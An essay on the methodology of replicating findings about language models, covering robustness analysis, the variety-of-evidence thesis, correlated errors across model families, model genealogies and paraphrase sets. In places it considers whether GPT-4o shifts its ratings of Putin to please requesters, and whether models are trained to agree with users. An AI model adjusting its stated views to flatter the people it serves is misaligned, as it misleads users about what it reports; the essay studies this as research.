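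Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that we should look for new methods that can rule out a still-plausible rival explanation of the earlier results, rather than for independent methods. A positive result from the new method should be very likely if the hypothesis is true and very unlikely if the rival explanation is true.

His main example is the history of Brownian motion. The botanist Robert Brown saw the motion in several kinds of pollen, but a vital force could still explain it. Brown therefore tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century, the main remaining explanation was the movement of molecules in the liquid.

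Many of these experiments were nearly identical. If a draft or a fault in the microscope had caused the motion in one, the same thing would probably have caused it in the next, so their errors were far from independent. Schupbach concludes that reliability independence does not describe how scientists reason in such cases. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that methods need to be independent only with respect to plausible sources of error.

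Schupbach's account also implies that a new result supports a hypothesis more when the rival it eliminates was more probable. Suppose that after the first experiment the favored hypothesis has a probability of 0.5, a rival has 0.3 and all other explanations together have 0.2. A second experiment then gives a result that is certain if the hypothesis is true and impossible if the rival is true. Even if every other explanation also predicts the result with certainty, the probability of the hypothesis rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 71 percent. If the rival had started at only 0.02 and the other explanations at 0.48, it would rise to only about 51 percent.

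For GPT-4o, one rival explanation is that the model rated Putin to please requesters who had told it which essay they needed. An experimenter could test this by removing that statement and keeping the essay and the rating scale. If the shift in ratings persisted, the rival explanation would lose much of its support, even though the two scripts would be almost identical and a researcher looking only for independence might consider the change minor.

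Two explanations can compete even if both could be true. GPT-4o's ratings might shift partly through something like dissonance and partly because favorable text makes more favorable text likely, as Lehr and colleagues acknowledged. Schupbach treats two compatible explanations as rivals if accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain. In that case, ruling out the influence of earlier text would restore any support that the dissonance explanation had lost to this simpler one.

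His derivation assumes that the new result almost completely eliminates the rival. He measures how well a hypothesis h explains a result e with the formula

[P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)],

which ranges from −1 to 1, and he requires a value near 1. With even starting odds, a method with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 scores (0.8 − 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. Experiments on language models will often be closer to this figure than to 1, since sampling and wording affect the answers. A rival then loses part of its probability and may need several tests to eliminate.

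Schupbach believed his account also covered agreement among theoretical models. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts the account for cases like Brownian motion but disputes this extension. Suppose several models of an epidemic all predict that a certain measure will end it. Even if the measure would work in the real world, that can't by itself explain why the models agree, because their predictions follow from their equations. To explain the agreement, the hypothesis must also include the claim that the models are adequate, and not merely by luck, for detecting whether the measure works.

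Harris compares this to reading a bathroom scale, where someone's weight explains the number on the display only if the scale is working. She argues that Schupbach's account fails in a large class of cases, when researchers want to confirm that a prediction their models share is true of the world, but the models make incompatible assumptions about the world. Models of epidemics, economies and the climate often make incompatible assumptions of this kind.

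Her limit could therefore matter when language models stand in for voters, but not when GPT-4o's own behavior is the subject.

### When more varied evidence confirms less

The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions to it in the early 2000s. Claveau and Grenier explain in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that Bovens and Hartmann treated an unreliable instrument as a randomizer, which gives positive results at a fixed rate regardless of the truth.

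Repeating a test with one instrument can provide stronger evidence than using a second instrument. Suppose an instrument has a one-in-ten chance of being reliable. If reliable, it is always right; if not, it gives a positive result at random one time in five. Two positive results from the same instrument have a joint likelihood ratio of 3.8, while one positive result from each of two such instruments has a ratio of only 2.4. Repetition is better here because an unreliable instrument would rarely give two positive results in a row, so the second is a sign that the instrument works. With this rate of random positives, repetition is better as long as the chance of reliability is below 37.5 percent. It is never better if random positives occur at least half the time.

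François Claveau objected that a faulty instrument is usually biased in the same direction each time, which is the more realistic assumption for many faults in language model experiments. A model that favors the first option in a list will favor it again on the next attempt, so repeating the question provides no evidence that the method works. Under Claveau's assumption, fully independent errors always provide more support than fully shared ones. He found that a partial increase in independence could still reduce support, but only when the sources were at least 82 percent likely to be unreliable.

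Claveau and Grenier then let the evidence vary in which consequence of the hypothesis it tests, as well as in its sources of error. They found that testing two different consequences can provide less support than testing one consequence twice, even when the sources are probably reliable.

In one of their examples, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50 percent, and a single source is 75 percent likely to be reliable. If the source is unreliable, there is a 33 percent chance that it always reports a positive result, and otherwise it always reports a negative one. Each consequence of the hypothesis occurs 33 percent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1 percent of the time if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79 percent. A second report on the same consequence doesn't change this, because the source always gives the same result for the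 same consequence. But a second positive report from that source on a different consequence lowers the probability to 67 percent.

The second positive report is suspicious because the two consequences would seldom occur together even if the hypothesis were true. A source that always reports positive results becomes the better explanation. The probability that the source is biased in this way rises from 8 percent to 39 percent after the first report and 67 percent after the second.

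Using r for the chance that the source is reliable, α for the chance that an unreliable source has a positive bias, and p and q for the probability of each consequence when the hypothesis is true and false, they show that testing two consequences with one source is better than testing one only if

rpq + α(1 − r)(p + q − 1) > 0.

The left side can be negative only when p + q is less than 1, which means the consequence is more reliably absent when the hypothesis is false than present when it is true. Many useful signs have this property, including many medical screening tests. The danger is greatest when p and r are low and α is high.

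The failure can also occur without a shared source. In another example, two sources have independent errors and are each 50 percent likely to be reliable. Two positive reports on the same consequence raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50 to 85 percent, while positive reports on two different consequences raise it only to 79 percent.

Something similar could happen if researchers used one language model to grade all of GPT-4o's answers. Suppose they look for signs that GPT-4o now favors Putin, such as a warmer biography or a milder account of a war, and each sign would appear only occasionally even if the change were real. If the grader marks every sign as present, they should suspect that it rates answers as warm regardless of their content. A person could read the same biography to test the grader before the researchers relied on it further.

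Claveau and Grenier calculate that a slight increase in the variety of consequences reduces support in roughly 28 percent of the combinations of values they considered. The frequency in practice may differ, because real experiments don't fall evenly across those combinations. They conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is a useful rule of thumb with many exceptions. The exceptions are a reason not to value variety for its own sake, but they don't weaken the case for avoiding shared errors, because evidence with completely independent errors still gives more support than evidence with completely dependent errors in every comparison they made.

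### Objections to triangulation

Jacob Stegenga has questioned whether scientists can ever establish that their methods are independent. He proposed that two methods are independent when their problematic assumptions are independent, but pointed out that there is no general way to identify which assumptions are problematic. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that scientists don't need a general criterion. They can investigate particular methods by testing them on something already well understood, or by changing a factor known to affect the phenomenon and checking whether the results of both methods change. Even if they can exclude only some shared errors, the agreement still provides some support.

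Stegenga and Menon are less optimistic, because multiplying likelihood ratios requires knowing how the methods behave together, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, and experimenters seldom know this. They also distinguish the claim that agreement raises a hypothesis's probability from the much stronger claim that it justifies believing that what the hypothesis describes exists. The mathematics of independence guarantees only some increase in support, which may be small. That is much weaker than the argument, often made by philosophers, that the agreement of many measurements of Avogadro's number would be a miracle if atoms didn't exist.

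With language models, researchers could estimate how often two methods fail together. They might train 100 copies of a model to keep the same opinion of Putin whatever essay they had read, then apply both methods to each copy. If each method falsely reported a change in 20 copies, both would be wrong on about 4 copies if their errors were independent. If both were wrong on 12, the joint false-positive rate would be 0.12, the same as in the earlier case with a one-half chance of a single source. The training might change how the copies respond to the tests, so the estimate would be imperfect, but it would be better than assuming the methods are independent because they look different.

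Besides arguing that methods often disagree, Stegenga objects that very different methods may produce results that nobody can compare. In economics, for example, one critic has pointed out that the firing rate of neurons and the abstract value a theory assigns to a choice are different kinds of quantity. Kuorikoski and Marchionni answer that triangulation requires evidence that both kinds of data vary with the same underlying cause, not a way to translate one into the other. The best way to get this evidence is to alter the cause and see whether both respond. A seven-point rating and a pattern of activations have no common unit either, but an experimenter can check whether an intervention on the model's opinion changes both.

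This reply works only if the experimenter can change the intended property. An intervention meant to alter GPT-4o's opinion of Putin might instead make all its language more positive. The rating and the activations would then change together even though neither measured an opinion of Putin.

The likelihood calculation also shows that independent methods too unreliable to establish a surprising claim alone can support it strongly together. If a claim has a 10 percent probability, one positive result from a method with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 raises it only to 31 percent. Positive results from two independent methods of this quality raise it to 64 percent, and results from three raise it to 88 percent. Hudson's dilemma, that a reliable method needs no help and unreliable ones can't provide any, is therefore wrong about such methods. Hudson is right about methods that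 are no better than guessing, because their likelihood ratio is 1 and combining any number of them leaves the probability unchanged.

Hudson also thinks that scientists whom philosophers describe as triangulating were really using additional methods to check one main method, which then supplied the evidence. He reads Perrin's work on Avogadro's number this way, and he argues that biologists rejected mesosomes because they came to trust a particular way of preparing bacteria, not because they counted the methods on each side. The philosopher Kent Staley has a milder view, in which a second result can serve as a backup in case an assumption behind the first turns out to be false.

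Kuorikoski and Marchionni accept that agreement can be evidence for a method as well as for a result. It mainly supports the result if scientists already have good reason to trust both methods, and the methods if they are already confident of the result. When both are doubtful, perhaps for the same reasons, agreement may support neither.

The same agreement shouldn't be counted as evidence twice. Suppose a new questionnaire and a new activation measure both indicate that GPT-4o favors Putin. A researcher can't conclude from this that the questionnaire is accurate and then cite its accuracy as a further reason to believe the result. The researcher needs separate evidence that the questionnaire is accurate, such as a test on a model whose preference is already known.

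## Replication across model families

Suppose models from five companies all rate Putin in line with the essay they have just written. The effect would then not be peculiar to GPT-4o, but researchers could still be wrong to conclude that it is real in each of the five models, or that language models in general have it.

If five models show the same effect because they were trained similarly, the effect is still present in all five. But their similar training makes them weaker evidence that untested models have it too, especially models with a different background. Similarly, four siblings with the same inherited heart condition all have it, but they are poor evidence of how common it is in the wider population.

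Shared training weakens the evidence for a real effect only when it makes the models vulnerable to the same flaw in the test, such as the cue about which essay the requesters wanted. In that case, the solution is to write a new script rather than test a sixth model.

### Routes of dependence

Models from different companies can resemble each other because their developers trained them on overlapping text. Many pretraining collections draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A developer can also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. This can also happen unintentionally, because recent web pages include text that earlier models wrote.

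Post-training provides another route, since developers may use the same public sets of instructions and ratings or follow the same published recipe. A developer can also start from weights that someone else has trained and adjust them, so the new model descends directly from the old one.

Company names don't reliably show whether two models share an ancestor. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, confirmed from the weights that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, descends from Meta's Llama 2. A researcher who counted Miqu-70B and Llama 2 as separate families because they came from different companies would have counted one family twice.

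Models can come to share different effects in different ways. Overlapping web text could give every model the same accounts of dissonance experiments. A shared post-training recipe could make them all agreeable. Some effects pass from one model to another only when both started from the same weights.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Most of the evidence on dependence between models comes from questions with known answers, where researchers can check whether models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They left out correct answers because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right.

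Kim and colleagues' first dataset held the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. In the second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 42.3 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for random picking. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

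Random picking is a low standard, however, because two unrelated models might both choose a tempting wrong option, such as the result of a common arithmetic slip. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely models in general are to choose each wrong option. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement still averaged 0.167 among the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 among those whose writing differed most. Part of this remaining agreement may reflect question difficulty, because the correction assumes that two models' errors fall on unrelated questions, but both models tend to get hard questions wrong.

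Spiro (2026) found a higher figure in forecasting. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "Yes" outcome on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for Yes and 0 for No. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs. It was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concluded that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise".

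The figure overstates the dependence between the models, because the same outcome enters each model's error. Two forecasters who chose their probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the question, would also have correlated errors. If their forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.2 and half the questions resolved Yes, the outcome would have a variance of 0.25 and each forecast a variance of 0.04. The correlation between their errors would then be 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86, which is higher than for the three models.

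The size of this contribution depends on how accurate and how varied the forecasts are, so the example doesn't show that the three models are independent. A better measure would correlate their forecasts separately for questions that resolved Yes and questions that resolved No. That would match the condition for multiplying likelihood ratios, which is that the forecasts are independent given the truth. Spiro compares 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is informative only if the human figures were calculated the same way.

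Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) faced the same problem in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* and dealt with much of it. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi problems from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion weights. Fermi problems ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody could know exactly. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

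The errors in two answers to the same question correlated at 0.906 across questions when the answers came from the same model, and at 0.591 when they came from different models. Part of the similarity between models arises because all 15 overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the crossover at about two million. But after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, the average errors of different models on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

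The researchers don't claim to know what causes the correlation. It could come from similar training text, misleading questions or mistakes in the answer key. An audit found likely mistakes in 5.5 percent of the key's answers, too few to be the main cause. The models were all fairly small and answered without extended reasoning, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current systems.

### The effective number of models

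Correlations like these have a simple consequence for averaging. Suppose n errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, whereas m independent errors would give σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, the number of independent errors that would average out equally well:

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 30 Fermi estimates, each from a different model, the effective sample size (n_eff) is 30/(1 + 29 × 0.591), or about 1.65, which matches the figure that Fortuna and Bertalanič report. For 30 estimates from one model, it is 1.10. As the number of estimates grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between estimates. Even thousands of models with estimates correlated at 0.591 would therefore be equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

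| Correlation between errors | Effective number for 5 models | For 30 models | For an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.591 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.7 |
| 0.906 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula describes how much errors cancel, but a bias that all the models share doesn't cancel. In the main Fermi experiment, all 15 models had a positive average error. If their biases had been independent, averaging the models would have reduced the typical bias by a factor of 3.87, the square root of 15. Instead, the bias of the combined estimate was the average of the individual biases.

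The correlations of 0.591 and 0.77 describe how errors vary from question to question, so putting either into this formula would not show how many independent replications of the essay effect five models provide. Two models might miss the same chemistry questions because they were trained on the same web pages, yet respond differently to their own essays because their developers trained them to treat opinions differently. Conversely, two models that share few mistakes might have learned the same agreeable manner from the same post-training data.

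For a behavioral effect, the relevant correlation is between effect sizes in different models. Suppose a researcher measures the rating shift in four models from each of three companies, and that shifts correlate at 0.8 within a company and are independent between companies. The four models from one company then count as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent models, and all twelve count as about 3.5. A fifth model from one of these companies would add almost nothing to that total, but a single model from a fourth independent company would add one full independent model. A researcher who can run only one more test should therefore usually choose a model from a new lineage, even without knowing the exact correlation.

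That advice assumes that related models are more alike, which is clearer in some datasets than in others. Fortuna and Bertalanič couldn't distinguish the error correlations of same-family pairs from those of other pairs. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by 6.6 percentage points in the larger dataset and 2.2 in the smaller one. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points in the larger dataset. In a third test, of 20 models' ratings of job applicants, they found no clear effect of company.

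These results may not conflict. The Fermi study had only 105 pairs of models, while 349 models form more than 60,000, enough to detect a modest difference. Each model appears in hundreds of those pairs, so the pairs are not separate pieces of evidence, and Tieman and Markou therefore resample whole models rather than pairs when they calculate uncertainty. Even if the family effect is genuine, it is small compared with the general agreement among all models, so choosing models from different companies removes only a little of the dependence on this type of question.

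### Four models and the world's writing systems

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) provides a good test of what agreement across developers can establish. Fukui asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether the script is written from right to left. Judged against Fukui's database, all four models were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 items. Each model answered between 74.5 and 81.5 percent of the items correctly, so if their errors were independent, all four would be expected to miss only about five of the same items.

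In 137 of the 172 cases, the models attributed to a script a feature that the database lists as absent. Fukui describes the four models as independent, and chose them from different companies partly to reduce the chance of shared training data. But Fukui explains their agreement by the text they all learned from, in which outsiders describe unfamiliar scripts as ancient, pictorial and sacred. If that explanation is right, the models are independent only in the sense that separate organizations built them.

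This doesn't undermine the claim that the four models give these answers. If the database is right, each model has a real tendency to attribute features to unfamiliar scripts that those scripts lack, and its origin in shared text doesn't make it an artifact. Fukui's own hypothesis is about that common source. But the agreement supports a claim about language models in general only to the extent that other models learn from similar text. A model that learned about these scripts mainly from the people who use them might not have the tendency, and testing these four can't show whether it would.

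The models were also tested with the same questions and answer key, which raises the more serious doubt. A single question, whether a script is used for religion, accounts for 75 of the 172 errors. In every case the database's answer is no and all four models answered yes. Fukui acknowledges that historians could reasonably code this feature differently, and defends some of the database's answers by saying that the script isn't primarily religious. But a script can be used for religion without being primarily religious, so the models may have answered the question correctly as asked.

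Fukui therefore repeated the analysis without religion. That left 97 shared errors. In 62 of them the models credited a script with a feature it lacked, and in the other 35 they missed a feature it had. This imbalance is smaller but still unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008). Four other features account for 62.9 percent of the remaining errors, and Fukui suggests that specialists should recode them too. One of these is right-to-left writing. The models all classify hieratic and demotic, two cursive Egyptian scripts, as running from right to left. This counts as an error because it differs from the database entry, but it matches standard descriptions of both scripts.

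In another of Fukui's comparisons, the models agreed very closely on which features they tended to misjudge (correlations of 0.86 to 0.98), but much less closely on which scripts they knew well (0.37 to 0.58). Fukui attributes the agreement on features to shared text. However, a loosely worded question or a strict coding rule would produce the same pattern, because every model received identical wording for each feature and the database presumably applied one rule to each feature across all 300 scripts. New wording and an independent answer key could separate these explanations, whereas testing more models from more companies could not.

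### Genealogies from outputs and weights

Company names are a poor guide to a model's ancestry, so researchers have developed ways to measure it. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) adapted a method that geneticists use to reconstruct the history of populations. They gave each model the openings of mathematical or computer-code texts and sampled its continuations, typically 32 for each of 128 openings. They treated each opening as a gene and each continuation as an allele, one of the gene's possible variants. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation, because models divide words into tokens differently.

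The similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁(a|g)P₂(a|g) / √[Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²],

where P₁(a|g) is the probability that the first model continues opening g with a, P₂(a|g) is the same for the second model, and the sums run over all openings and continuations. Suppose there is only one opening. If one model continues it with "the" 80 percent of the time and "a" 20 percent, and another does so 60 and 40 percent of the time, S is 0.56/0.595, or about 0.94. The distance between them is −log S, and a standard algorithm turns the distances between many models into a tree.

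The tree built from mathematical texts had the right shape for five descendants of Mistral 7B whose history was public. Yax and colleagues also applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models, and most of the known families appeared as clusters. But the Pythia, OPT and Falcon models were mixed together, although they come from different organizations. Yax and colleagues link this to training text, since Pythia, OPT and one of the Falcon models were each trained on a version of Common Crawl. Closeness on the tree can therefore reflect similar training text as well as descent. This would be a flaw in a history of models, but it helps someone planning a replication, who wants to avoid both types of dependence. The method works less well for models available only through a chat service, because the service adds hidden text to the prompt.

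Tieman and Markou used a different distance, based on file compression. They collected each model's answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of answers, both separately and joined together. If C(x) and C(y) are the compressed lengths of two answers and C(xy) is the length of the two joined, the distance is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

If two answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 150 together, the distance is 50/120, or 0.42. Two nearly identical answers have a distance close to zero, because adding the second barely increases the compressed size. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that came from how often each character occurred.

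Models that were farther apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95 percent interval −0.309 to −0.122), after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for similarity in the meaning of their answers. The association was negative on all ten sets but weak. A researcher could use the measure to choose a varied group of models, but not to establish that two particular models are independent, let alone independent for an effect like the rating shift.

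If a model's weights are public, researchers can test its descent more directly. A developer could reorder the thousands of hidden units in each layer without changing what the network does, so two networks that start from separate random weights should have similar units in the same positions only by chance. A network that descends from another mostly keeps its parent's order. Zhu and colleagues matched the most similar units of two networks and tested whether the matches fell in the same positions more often than chance would allow. Among 21 models, they correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including a mathematical model and its parent, which were separated by 750 billion tokens of further training.

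The test detects only whether two models descend from the same starting weights. Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if they began from separate random weights, even if both learned from the same text or one learned from the other's outputs. To check for false alarms, they trained two models with the OLMo architecture on the same dataset, using different starting weights and a different order of text. The test correctly classified them as independent. But if both models showed the essay effect, they should not count as independent evidence about language models in general.

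Outputs and weights can also give different impressions of whether two models are related. Meta's CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its next-token probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than those of two models with separate starting weights did. A researcher who compared only outputs might mistake CodeLlama for an unrelated model.

### Correcting for descent

Linguists face a similar problem when they look for general patterns in the world's languages. Spanish and Portuguese share many features because both come from Latin, so they don't count as two separate confirmations of a pattern. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, finds that across 1,182 languages, those with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds, with a correlation of 0.39 if each language counts as an independent case. When Jäger separates differences between language families from differences within them,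 the correlation is 0.58 between families but −0.07 within them. The overall pattern may therefore reflect the history and geography of a limited number of families.

Another pattern remained after correcting for shared descent. Languages that use prefixes also tend to place prepositions before nouns, while those that use suffixes tend to place the equivalent words after nouns. The correlation was 0.79 when Jäger treated 422 languages as independent and 0.71 between families. It was unclear from the data whether the correlation also held within families.

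The same analysis would suit a claim such as "larger models show a bigger essay effect". Suppose one company makes mostly large models and also trains them to be agreeable, while another makes small, blunt ones. Across all models, size would correlate with the effect even if size had no influence on it. Comparing large and small models within each company would show whether this had happened, provided their post-training was similar.

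Jäger also describes a finer correction that uses a family tree, in which the expected similarity between two languages falls exponentially with their distance along the branches. Researchers could try this with a tree of models, but they would have far fewer families. Zhu and colleagues' 21 models belong to only six unrelated groups, whereas Jäger's tree includes 84 families with at least four languages each. Features also spread between model families through distillation and shared text, much as neighboring languages borrow from each other, and a tree doesn't capture borrowing. Jäger notes that contact between languages needs a separate correction.

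Changing the models' ancestry is often better than correcting for it. If a developer has published a model's training data as well as its weights, a researcher can train copies that differ in one factor. To investigate the essay effect, the researcher might give two copies of the same pretrained model identical post-training, except that only one receives examples that reward agreeing with the user. If only that copy's ratings followed the essay, agreeableness would be the likely cause. At greater expense, the researcher could remove accounts of dissonance research from the pretraining text and retrain the model from scratch.

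Two such copies would count as closely related, but their similarity helps here because it leaves fewer explanations for a difference between them. Experiments like this are practical mainly with small models, so a researcher would still have to check whether large commercial models behave the same way.

### Shared text or a shared world

Agreement between models is weaker evidence about models in general when it comes from common training. But models may resemble each other for another reason, and their agreement would then generalize further. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, arguing that as models improve, their internal representations become more alike because they are all learning the structure of the same world. They included both image models and text models, and shared training text can't easily explain a resemblance between the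 two.

Kim and colleagues mention later work that fits this idea. Researchers have translated one model's internal representations into another's, and have found similar activations at similar depths in different networks. Kim and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why models make the same errors. But these findings would also be expected if the models had learned from much the same text.

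Shared errors are a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis. If better models agree more because they represent the world more accurately, they should converge on right answers, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also agree more when they are wrong. Shared text could easily explain this, because a widely repeated mistake can mislead every model trained on it. A defender of the shared-world explanation could reply that accurate models err mostly on questions where the available evidence is misleading, so any good reasoner would make the same errors. Mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared errors, especially among accurate models.

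All 15 models in the Fermi study pull their estimates toward a middling size, which neither explanation quite fits. They may have learned this from similar text, but a statistician with poor information would also move an estimate toward typical values to reduce the average error. In that case the models would agree because they had arrived at similar solutions to the same problem. A model trained on completely different text might do the same, so this type of agreement would be better evidence about language models in general than agreement on a common misconception.

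Researchers could separate the explanations by training models on text that doesn't overlap, or by testing models on questions where popular belief and fact diverge. If models trained on separate text still agreed, and mainly on the facts, shared sentences would be a poor explanation. Spiro found that the three models' biases across five subject areas closely resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared (r = 0.87), and suggested that the models had inherited them. This evidence is not decisive, because the correlation rests on only five data points (p = 0.053), and trying to predict the same events could also give people and models similar biases.

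For the essay effect, the two explanations are especially hard to tell apart. People who praise a politician in writing usually think well of him, so a model that has learned how people behave should predict a favorable rating after a favorable essay. This pattern exists in the world, but a language model learns it almost entirely from text. An experimenter could remove the pattern by training a small model on text in which people often argue for positions they don't hold, such as records of school debates followed by the speakers' real opinions. If the model's ratings no longer followed its essays, the effect would depend on a pattern in ordinary writing, and finding it in five commercial models would be weak evidence that a model trained on different text would show it.

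## Agreement across wordings and languages

A flaw in the Putin script could affect every company's model in the same way, so researchers also need to reword or translate the script. A paraphrase set is a group of prompts with different wording but the same intended meaning. If the effect appears under every prompt in the set, no single phrase is responsible, though something all the prompts share could be.

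### Why near-copies count for little

Suppose a researcher makes ten versions of the script by replacing "true perceptions" with "honest views", "sincere opinions" and similar phrases. The versions have the same sentences in the same order, so they share most of their peculiarities. If the errors they introduce correlate at 0.9, the formula for the effective number of models gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent wordings.

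Training can tie a behavior to a feature of the prompt that light rewording doesn't change. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, each written for one purpose and often in one style. If the prompts in a coding collection are unusually formal, a model may learn to answer formal requests with code. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. The model evidently could add the numbers, but something about the prompt triggered a correction.

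Murray and colleagues found such failures with a program that combines prompt features, has a language model score the responses for a particular fault, and then favors the features that led to high scores. To check that the failures didn't depend on exact wording, they took the top 45 prompts from each of nine experiments, wrote 20 altered versions of each prompt, and sampled 100 responses to every version, for a total of 90,000 responses per experiment. In most experiments the average failure rate was in the tens of percent, and rewording the prompts lowered it only slightly.

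This is good evidence that the failures are repeatable and don't depend on exact phrasing. But the altered versions kept the substance of the original prompts, and probably many of the features that the search had selected. If the short yes-or-no format triggers the correction, 20 questions in that format will all trigger it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model contradicts correct statements put to it in roughly this way than that it tends to contradict its users.

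Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, made larger changes. They studied how small models learn to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John visit a store, and the sentence breaks off just before naming the person who gets a drink from John. The right answer is Mary, but for a short period early in training the models more often choose John. At its lowest point, one model chose correctly between the two names 31.7 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. The figure was 30.0 percent with new sentence templates and 34.2 percent with new templates and new names.

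An experimenter can produce hundreds of prompts from one template by inserting different names. Dahiya and Blondin accounted for this when they calculated the uncertainty of their later experiments. They resampled the templates first and then the prompts within each template, which kept prompts from the same template together. Resampling the prompts individually would treat 500 prompts from five templates as 500 separate pieces of evidence.

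### Drawing the set and checking its meaning

The essay effect is a claim about what GPT-4o does when someone asks for its opinion after an essay, and there are countless ways to ask. Researchers should therefore treat the wordings they test as a sample from a larger population. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses the standard term "random facet" for a condition of measurement treated this way, in its case essay tasks and raters. Psychologists use the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for the mistake of analyzing a few sampled stimuli as though they were the only ones that mattered. An experimenter who makes this mistake may attribute to the treatment an effect that came from the particular stimuli sampled. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) extends the criticism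 to studies that take one response per prompt, because they can mistake random variation between responses for an effect of the prompt.

Before sampling, the researcher has to define the population of wordings. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires that all variants measure the same thing, and so holds constant the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring. A new answer format, for example, can amount to a new method. The wordings should differ as much as possible within those limits. Several people could each write a few without seeing one another's versions, varying the length, sentence structure and formality. Having a language model paraphrase one original takes less work, but its versions may keep the original's structure.

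The researcher should fix the set of prompts before seeing any results. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* notes that researchers don't usually report every prompt they tried, which leaves room for honest error and selective reporting. Messing cites a re-evaluation of studies that used language models to label text, in which a malicious analyst could reverse the sign of 68 percent of the statistically significant effects by choosing the model and the prompt.

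Small edits can also change the question. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) mentions a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5 percent to zero when an object was on a box rather than in it. An object on a box is normally in plain view, so the edit changes what a person in the story could know. The drop may reflect a serious failure of reasoning, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 fails when the same question is reworded.

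Readers who don't know the hypothesis can check whether any version in a paraphrase set differs in meaning from the others. A researcher can also run every version on cases with an obvious answer. If a wording of the Putin script produces odd ratings even for a politician the model has just written a sentence calling a hero, the wording is probably confusing. Researchers must use checks like these to decide whether to drop a wording, not its result on the effect under study.

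### The generalizability coefficient

Generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources and then predicts how reliable a different design would be. For comparing models, its coefficient is

G = σ²m/(σ²m + σ²mw/nw + σ²e/(nw·nr)).

The term σ²m is the variance between models in their long-run scores, each averaged over the whole population of wordings. The interaction variance, σ²mw, measures how much the effect of wording differs between models. The residual variance, σ²e, is the variation among one model's repeated answers to one wording. Each model answers each of nw wordings nr times. G is the share of the variance in the models' observed averages that reflects lasting differences between them.

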